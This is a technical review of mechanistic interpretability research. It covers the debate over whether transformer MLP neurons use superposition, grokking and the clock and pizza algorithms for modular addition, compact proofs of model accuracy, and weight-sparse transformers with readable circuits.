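A transformer could use superposition in the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to, and among the MLP neurons, which do much of the computing. The evidence for each is quite different, although researchers have often treated them as a single claim. Since October 2026, several authors have argued that superposition among MLP neurons is rare.

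Some overlap in the residual stream is unavoidable, because far more tokens and neurons write to it than it has dimensions. The dispute is mostly about whether features also overlap in the neurons.

Superposition among MLP neurons would mean that a layer computes more features than it has neurons, with each neuron contributing to several unrelated features. The toy network with 50 neurons and 100 features did this. A researcher who read such a layer one neuron at a time would see only mixtures of features and would first have to separate them, for example with sparse autoencoders. If each neuron already has a clear function, that step may be unnecessary.

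### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The idea that real networks use superposition comes in large part from one circuit. In 2019 Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata noticed that InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs, and they published the example the next year in *Zoom In*. They thought the network was storing the car signal there for later neurons to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata admits that he has never seen another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

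Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. Cammarata reports that the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI used language models to explain neurons automatically. Even by its most generous measure, only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons counted as interpretable.

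*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues as further evidence that individual neurons respond to unrelated inputs. That study used sparse probing, which trains classifiers on the activations of only a few neurons. Shone and Dunlap give two other reasons why the field moved away from neurons. Models seemed to represent the same concept differently from one layer to the next, and recalling a single fact seemed to involve many neurons.

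Most of this evidence is indirect. It shows that people and language models could not find short descriptions of what activates a neuron. Superposition would explain the failure, but so would weak tools, badly trained layers or a search for the wrong kind of pattern.

### InceptionV1, retrained

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, blames all three. Cammarata calls the essay, published in October 2026, informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. The essay's clearest experiment concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where the original researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn, and 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were then easy to interpret. Retraining the original architecture still produced messy deep layers, so better tools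 can't be the whole explanation.

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network over a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks use the same neuron for unrelated things when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have been the hardest to interpret. Cammarata found them just as easy to interpret, with neurons that covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars.

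A more extreme version of this test appears in 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese technology site's summary of the essay. Cammarata cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. No path bypasses this layer, so all information had to pass through those ten neurons. All ten were interpretable. One neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

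This is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. In the 2022 toy networks, features that occur together merged into one direction when dimensions were very scarce. Sparse, independent features were the ones that shared dimensions. Curves at neighbouring angles often activate the same detectors, and few photographs contain no curves, so the toy results suggest merging here too. Obscure facts in a language model are rarer and less related to one another, so they are a better place to look for superposition.

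The essay also reinterprets the two standard examples from 2020. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts now looks like a detector for V shapes. According to 雷峰网, it also responds to flames and to the spreading jets of a fireboat, while round objects such as balls and wheels make its activation negative. The V-shape interpretation is more convincing than a label that only covers the original examples, because nobody would have predicted the fireboat from "cats or cars".

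The supposed dog neurons respond to objects that are symmetrical and face the camera. Dogs are much more common than cars in the training photographs, so images that researchers optimised to excite these neurons tended to turn into dogs. Cammarata's team traced the signal, cut connections to see what changed, and found that information about a car facing forwards continues into the detectors for both cars and dogs. The 2020 interpretation required a later neuron that decodes the combination as a hidden car, but no later neuron does this.

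### How a neuron might acquire odd jobs

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to *recursive generalization*. In this account, a neuron starts by detecting one thing, and during training it comes to detect related things, then things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic, although each step makes sense.

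Superposition would explain the same observation differently. On this account, two features share a neuron because they rarely interfere with each other, so which features end up together is close to arbitrary. If that is right, knowing one feature a neuron represents barely helps in guessing the others.

Recursive generalization is hard to verify because a chain of associations can connect almost anything. 雷峰网 gives a chain from rapeseed flowers through yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields to broccoli. A reader could probably invent a similar one for broccoli and fire engines. Cammarata has watched neurons grow during training, which is better evidence than a chain constructed afterwards, because the order in which the steps appeared could have contradicted the explanation. Another useful test would be to shuffle branches among neurons and see whether judges find equally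 plausible chains in the shuffled sets.

### Two poles and one job

In many current language models, including the Qwen and Llama families, an MLP neuron is more complicated than the max(0, …) of a simple network. Its activation is the product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here x is the residual stream entering the layer, and g and u are two lists of weights. SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth version of the ReLU. It acts as a gate because it is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector w by its activation a and adds the result to the residual stream. For example, if g·x = 4 and u·x = −2, the activation is about −7.9, so the neuron adds −7.9w. If g·x = −4 instead, the gate is almost shut and the activation is about 0.14.

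Such a neuron can fire strongly in either direction. Cammarata calls the two directions its poles and judges them separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters.

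These numbers are much better than those of 2023, but they do not measure the same thing. The models are different, the tools are better, and related functions no longer count against a neuron. Counting poles rather than whole neurons also makes neurons look more specialised. If 90 per cent of poles have a single function and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 per cent of neurons have a single function at each pole, and those two functions may differ.

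In the toy models, the simplest form of superposition is two features at opposite ends of one dimension. A neuron with Roman law at one pole and knitting at the other would be an example, yet the audit would record two clean poles. This problem doesn't arise when the poles are ends of one scale, as with pointed and round shapes. Percentages for single poles can't show how often a neuron's two poles are unrelated.

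### Removing the weakest activations

The following month, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Instead of one large MLP, each layer has many small ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations among the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent.

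To see what the strong activations do, they then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into modes, or distinct computational roles. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

An AI agent experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it, which Tigges and colleagues gave to a second model and tested in three ways:

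- The second model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95 per cent accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It estimated the neuron's activation token by token. In the range of strong activations, these estimates undid 73 per cent of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone.
- It wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a body of 10 billion tokens.

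The last two tests are more demanding. A passage about Denver differs from random text in many ways, so even a description as vague as "American places" might do well at telling them apart. Writing text that beats 10 billion tokens requires a fairly good idea of what activates the neuron, though the neuron could also respond to something the description leaves out.

All of these sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the first test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent, whereas the first test had fixed the number of neurons. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest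 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
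| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's figure of 7.8 per cent also leaves out the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons, the proportion of active neurons kept rose to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the proportion needed to 12 per cent.

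Some of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons may come from the router. A neuron that only receives certain tokens will look selective even if it would respond to many others. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The study did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the result may not apply there.

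Neither side's sparsity results settle whether neurons are in superposition, because a neuron can be silent on most tokens and still respond to several unrelated things when it fires. In fact, toy networks use superposition when features are sparse. A count of active neurons is therefore not enough to support the title *LLMs are not already clean*, and the 92.2 per cent figure is equally weak evidence for the other side. The descriptions and modes are better evidence because they concern what the neurons do.

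### What a neuron adds to the stream

Past researchers mostly judged neurons by the inputs that activate them, but Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes "John" in both cases, though it looks like a typical polysemantic neuron if judged only by its inputs. An automated description of the neuron, based on the text that activates it, does not mention John.

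Shone and Dunlap interpreted the neurons' output vectors with a tool called the J-lens. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This result is more direct evidence about superposition than a list of the texts that activate a neuron. In the toy network that computed absolute values, a shared neuron wrote to the outputs of both its features even when only one was present, and another neuron cancelled the error. If language models often worked this way, and the J-lens could detect it, double contributions should be common.

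The measurement may still miss some sharing. An unwanted contribution could be too weak to show up beside the main one, even if thousands of such contributions add up. The measurement also covers only purposes a neuron serves at once, so it could miss a neuron that served one purpose in legal text and another in recipes.

The other two objections to neurons also looked weaker after Shone and Dunlap's experiments. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Making the model get a fact wrong did usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This suggests how a model could store more facts than it has neurons without using superposition, with each fact depending on a different combination of neurons that have clear meanings.

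### How much counts as one job

The John neuron has two functions if classified by topic and only one if classified by output. Both classifications are valid, but they give very different estimates of how polysemantic a network is. Tigges and colleagues accept that whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on what counts as a single concept, so they classify neurons by computational role and treat the topics of the activating texts as secondary.

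The threshold for counting an activation matters just as much. Qwen3-32B has a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds more weakly to stories of other voyages, and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Cammarata regards these topics as related to the *Titanic*, and says that neurons' weaker activations are usually for related things rather than arbitrary ones. In small samples that Cammarata examined closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. A stricter judge who also counted weak activations might call the *Titanic* neuron a mixture of ships, disasters and Edwardian engineering.

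Cammarata doubts that a single score is useful and included one mainly because early readers felt lost without it. Measurement errors also make some neurons look messier than they are, so a looser standard isn't the only reason the estimates have improved. One tool listed unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat".

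Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if the aim is to describe what a neuron mostly does. Tigges and colleagues found that the model depends most on a neuron's strongest activations, and that they can describe these most precisely. But the 2.9 per cent rise in loss is an average, so the rise could be much larger on a few unusual tokens, and people who want to rule out dangerous behaviour care about unusual inputs.

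*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, makes a similar point about the choice of text. An explanation that works on familiar documents may fail on nonsense, on attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules, or on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Interpretability would be most useful in those cases, since people can often predict what a model will do with ordinary text by reading the prompt.

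### Superposition in the residual stream only

The new results could be reconciled with the toy models if superposition occurs only in the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linda Linsefors (2026) proposes this for well-trained models near full capacity. Linsefors argues that compression is much more necessary in the stream than in the neurons, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Neurons could correct the resulting errors, but the drawbacks would probably outweigh the benefits.

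A rough calculation shows why noise is a problem. Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and neurons write vectors of length 1 in random directions. The typical overlap between two such vectors is small, 1/√4096 or 1/64. But the sum of random overlaps grows as the square root of their number, so if 4,096 neurons are active at strength 1, their accidental effect on another neuron's input is typically about 64 × 1/64 = 1, as large as the effect of one neuron aimed straight at it. Training can arrange the directions better than chance, but a layer still benefits from neurons whose gates stay shut under small disturbances, and a gate is harder to set when it serves several unrelated features.

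Linsefors also points to work by Goodfire that decomposed a network's weights into simple components. The decomposition yielded fewer active components in the MLP layers than there were neurons, whereas a layer that computed more features than it had neurons should presumably yield more. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the decomposition finds every component. Linsefors presents the overall view as a current belief, and the argument from noise does not establish how much noise a real model can tolerate.

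The usual picture of superposition assumes that features in the residual stream are directions. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tested this assumption with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task.

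Both results conflict with the properties that Olah considered essential to linear features, namely that they combine by addition and grow stronger when scaled up. But Hewitt trained these vectors to behave strangely, so they show only that a model does not process every direction linearly. The features it normally uses may still be linear. Even so, in practice, a direction that produces a behaviour at one strength may not be the model's representation of that behaviour.

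### From readable neurons to an understood network

At the 2.9 per cent threshold, the largest Gemma 3 model uses about 286,000 neurons on every token. Even if nearly every neuron had an accurate label, a list of 286,000 labels would not explain why the model produced a particular word.

The connections between neurons are a separate problem. When an earlier neuron writes the vector w and a later one reads with weights g, the strength of their direct connection is g·w. In a crowded residual stream, many of these products are probably interference weights like those in the toy networks. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, recall that Anthropic found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between learned features that were never active together in millions of tokens. A wiring diagram based on the weights alone would include all these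 connections, even if every part were clearly labelled.

Turner and colleagues therefore trained a one-layer transformer small enough to study its connections individually. They scored each connection by how strongly it affects the output and whether that effect helps or harms the model. Superposition in the residual stream makes this work necessary even if MLP neurons are as readable as Goodfire believes.

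Several researchers made related objections when Cammarata's essay attracted wide attention. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the debate, gives three. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. He also thought Cammarata had used the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

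All three responded in October, before Tigges and colleagues or Shone and Dunlap published their measurements. It is no longer fair to call the claim about individual neurons "little more than a hunch". Hilton's objection is harder to answer because it concerns how much of a model's behaviour anyone can explain, and labelling each neuron leaves most of that behaviour unexplained. Cammarata has acknowledged that some readers took the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

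Labelled neurons can be useful even without a full explanation of the network's computation. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), for example, neurons chosen for their apparent meaning generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search. So far, researchers have come closest to a full explanation in networks trained on a single small problem.

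## Small networks taken apart completely

To account for everything a network does, researchers need a task with few possible inputs and a known right answer to each. Modular addition is one such task. It is ordinary addition that wraps round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping at 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so they could check the network on every one.

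The network reads three tokens, "a b =", and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. It has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The team trained it on 30 per cent of the pairs, about 3,800, and it eventually answered nearly all the rest correctly too. In training, it learned to add numbers by turning them into angles.

### Addition by rotation

On a 12-hour clock, each hour spans 30 degrees. Ten o'clock is at 300 degrees, and three more hours add 90, which makes 390. That is the same position as 30 degrees, or one o'clock.

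The network does much the same with 113 positions. For a whole number k and w = 2πk/113, the embedding turns a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), a point on a circle at angle wa, and does the same for b. Adding 113 to a number moves its point through exactly k full turns, so the network needs no extra step to wrap around.

Next, the attention and MLP layers find the point at angle w(a + b), using two identities from school trigonometry:

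cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These identities involve multiplying a term that depends on a by a term that depends on b. An attention head can do this because it multiplies what it copies by an attention weight, and both can depend on the input. Two of the four heads worked this way, and the other two mainly strengthened the signal.

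The last step gives each candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output weights can store them. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With a single frequency, though, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the next best. If k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores cos(2π/113) = 0.9985, which is 0.0015 less than the right answer. Other values of k only rearrange the same 113 scores. With k = 14, for example, an answer 8 away from the right one gets the second-highest score, because 8 × 14 = 112, one short of 113.

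A second frequency can rule that rival out. With k = 35, an answer that is 8 away scores −0.990, so its total across the two frequencies is 0.008, compared with 2 for the right answer. The network used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, 16 away, would score 2.59.

The size of the gap matters because the network turns differences between scores into probabilities. A difference of 10 makes one answer about 22,000 times as likely as another. To reach that difference, a network with one frequency would have to multiply its scores by about 6,500, compared with about 4 for a network with these five. Weight decay penalised large weights during training, so using several frequencies incurred a much smaller penalty than using one.

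The network's internals fit this account closely. The embedding had substantial components at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the scores. The team also tested the account by ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, but deleting everything except the five reduced it by 70 per cent, so what the explanation left out was mostly noise. Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, used the same method, each with its own three or four frequencies.

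### Gradual learning behind a sudden jump

From its test results, the network seemed to learn addition all at once. After about 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data, it had memorised the training pairs but still did badly on unseen ones. Its accuracy on unseen pairs approached 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delayed jump, known as *grokking*, in 2022.

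Since Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, they could look for traces of it earlier in training. They used two measures of progress:

- *Restricted loss* is the error that remains when only the key frequencies contribute to the scores. It indicates how well the network would do by rotation alone.
- *Excluded loss* is the error on the training pairs after removing just those frequencies. It indicates how well the network would do from memory.

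During the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell and restricted loss stayed high, as expected of a network that was memorising. Over the next 8,000 epochs, the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was switching from memory to rotation, even on pairs it already got right. Test loss dropped only between about 9,400 and 14,000 epochs, when the network shed the memorised part. The rotation method had formed well before this drop, but leftover memorisation was spoiling the answers to unseen pairs.

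Weight decay seems to drive the change, because rotation needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of pairs. These networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes later work by Varma and colleagues that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. Their theory predicted that a network that had already generalised would go back to memorising if it was trained further on a small enough set of examples. Experiments confirmed this "ungrokking", which supports the theory more strongly than another good fit to the original curves would, because nobody had seen the effect before.

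The two progress measures depend on hindsight. Calculating restricted loss requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use, and Nanda and colleagues could not say in advance when the jump would come. They hoped that similar measures might one day help to predict sudden new abilities in larger models, but researchers would then have to recognise a mechanism while it was still forming.

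Finding the algorithm also does not explain why training arrives at it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes that the network first memorises, then goes through two further stages in which weight decay prunes noise and sharpens the frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier work had not fully explained why frequencies appear at all, and traces them to statistics of the training data.

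### Clocks and pizzas

A small change to the design can produce a different algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add numbers modulo 59, but in some of them they fixed the attention so that a and b always received equal shares. Those networks could not use attention to multiply. They simply averaged the two points on the circle, and the average is

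cos(w(a−b)/2) × ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

This midpoint lies on a line at half the required angle, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are. The neurons then have to double the angle. They can do so roughly with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The final score is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the midpoints for each answer fall into a pair of opposite slices. They call the earlier method the Clock.

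The Pizza works poorly for numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the exact centre, so the midpoint is the same whether the sum is 8 or 10. No two of 59 positions are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. When the researchers reduced a Pizza network's embedding to a single circle, it got only 32.8 per cent of pairs right, and with three circles it got 91.4 per cent. A Clock network reduced to three circles still got every pair right. The scores from an isolated circle of the Pizza network also fitted the Pizza formula better than the Clock formula, with 99 per cent of the variance explained against 75 per cent.

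Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the attention from fixed to fully trainable and found a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched closer to the fully trainable end. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, across a range of widths and attention settings, arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others used lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left these networks' algorithms for future study. A complete account of one network may therefore not apply to another trained on the same task.

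The Pizza explanation was also incomplete. Zhong and colleagues had run every input to confirm that the neurons double the angle, but had not explained how. Nanda and colleagues had likewise described the inputs and outputs of their MLP layer, but not how it turned one into the other. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this step for Pizza networks. Each neuron has an input angle φ and an output angle of almost exactly 2φ. The angles are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral, as a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. The integral equals ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the score the task requires. In the network they studied most closely, the approximation was off by 3 to 5 per cent.

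Yip and colleagues also explained why the scores of this supposed Pizza network, taken as a whole, fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula (98 per cent of the variance explained against 86 per cent). Someone who judged the network by its scores alone would therefore have named the wrong mechanism. The better fit came from a weaker signal in each neuron at twice its main frequency, which helps most when a and b are nearly opposite, where the Pizza signal fades.

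*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that Clocks and Pizzas are both versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that you can identify any number from 0 to 14 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. Each remainder leaves an evenly spaced list of candidates, and only one number is on both lists. Since the modulus, 59, is prime, a network can do this only approximately. Neurons with frequency 15 respond to numbers about 59/15 = 3.93 apart, or roughly every fourth number. Neurons with other frequencies have other spacings, and the right answer is the number they all respond to.

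The five frequencies of the original network can be read the same way. Frequency 14 leaves candidates about 8 apart, and frequency 35 then eliminates the nearest of them. This shared description is simpler and covers more networks, but it leaves out the detail that explains why a Pizza has trouble with opposite numbers. Predicting a particular network's mistakes still requires knowing which version it uses.

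### Explanations that shorten a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to score competing explanations of a network. People who understand a network should be able to guarantee how accurate it is without running it on every input. A better explanation should give a guarantee that takes less computation and comes closer to the true accuracy.

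The guarantee comes from a program that examines the weights and returns a number, together with a proof that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A program that always returns zero meets this condition but is useless, and one that tries every input gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. An explanation is useful if it makes it possible to prove a bound above zero without trying every input.

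Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer. The transformers read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it, then copied the number that received the most. One proof used the structure of attention to show that only sequences with at most three different numbers needed checking: the largest, the last and one other. Shorter proofs relied on more of the explanation and replaced more of the checking with worst-case estimates.

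| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and the shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the network. When a proof treated attention as depending only on the size of each number, its guarantee tended to be tighter for networks that came closer to behaving this way. This is some evidence that more accurate explanations give tighter guarantees.

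The main obstacle is the part of a network that looks like noise. A proof has to cover the case where small unexplained errors combine in the worst possible way, even if they nearly cancel in practice. Suppose each layer can at most double the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own. After ten layers, the provable limit on the error is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10, although the real error might be close to 0.01. Some of the cruder proofs in the study guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003 per cent for networks that were almost always right.

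Gross co-wrote each of the main follow-ups, which have had mixed results. For the Pizza networks, Yip and colleagues proved, without running every input, that the error in the integral was at most 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. This bound is more than ten times the actual error.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to settle a disagreement about how networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. One earlier team had concluded that such networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them, and another that they sort rearrangements into subsets called cosets. Wu and colleagues found a structure both teams had overlooked, a small set of vectors that the matrices only reorder.

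To test this explanation, their program builds an idealised network from it and calculates the margin by which the right answer wins. It then calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than that limit, the real network must be right. The program ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. The two earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. For the remaining networks, a weak guarantee could mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the proof is too loose.

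All these proofs required people to work out a strategy by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to generate them from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with one set of learned features. The experiments used small language models, including one with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The method gave meaningful bounds on the error within single MLP layers, but across the whole model the errors accumulated until the bound was too loose to guarantee anything.

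### Training networks to be readable

Researchers can also make the task easier by changing the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers with most of their weights set to zero. After every training step, they zeroed all but the largest weights in each matrix. They kept fewer weights as training went on, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread one concept over many dimensions, so the constraint should discourage superposition.

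The models learned to predict Python code. The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they used a second training process to find the smallest circuit that could still do it well with every other part of the network fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

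The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the place where the string ends.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.02 among 100, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched brackets in a comment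 before a flat list. These successful predictions are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because they could easily have failed.

The team explained three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The description of the bracket-counting circuit leaves out 11 of its attention channels and 48 of its neurons. In the more complicated tasks, concepts were still somewhat spread across several nodes that also served other functions.

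Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser gives simpler circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has simpler circuits and makes better predictions. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and thought weight-sparse models were unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

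A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested single weights in OpenAI's coding model and in a sparse model trained on simple stories. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights had an understandable role on their own, and this fraction was far larger than in dense models.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type of mark. The procedure had a weaker effect on a second task. If bridges can be made reliable, a sparse model of one narrow but important behaviour, such as deception,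 might be practical even when a sparse copy of the whole model is not.

### From 12,769 questions to a language model

Modular addition is good evidence that ordinary training can produce an algorithm that people can find in the weights and write down in a few lines. But the researchers already knew the trigonometry, so they could recognise it when periodic patterns appeared in the activations. They would not have this advantage in studying how a large language model answers a legal question, because there is no comparable formula for a good answer.

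Nanda and colleagues could test their network on every input, which nobody can do for a language model. The network's only task was addition. They point out that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks, and that analysing even their small network took a lot of manual work.

Better tools may reduce the work of explaining a network, but the explanation may still be long. Gao and colleagues expect that, even on optimistic assumptions, their method would produce enormous circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models, and that people might need AI to make sense of them. They also allow that some of what these models do may have no simple description at all. Success on addition can't rule this out, because addition was already known to have a simple description.

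The bracket mistake is more encouraging, since an explanation from a sparse model correctly predicted an error in dense ones. But those models were small, and the prediction concerned only one behaviour. Most circuit research on large language models has also begun with one behaviour at a time, using experiments that change a few activations to see whether the output changes as expected.

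## Intervention experiments that localise computation

Probes detect only correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues note, so they can find information that a network never uses. For example, an early layer might write a prompt's language into two directions of the residual stream while later layers read only the first. A probe trained on the second direction could then identify the language perfectly, even though deleting that direction would not change the model's output.

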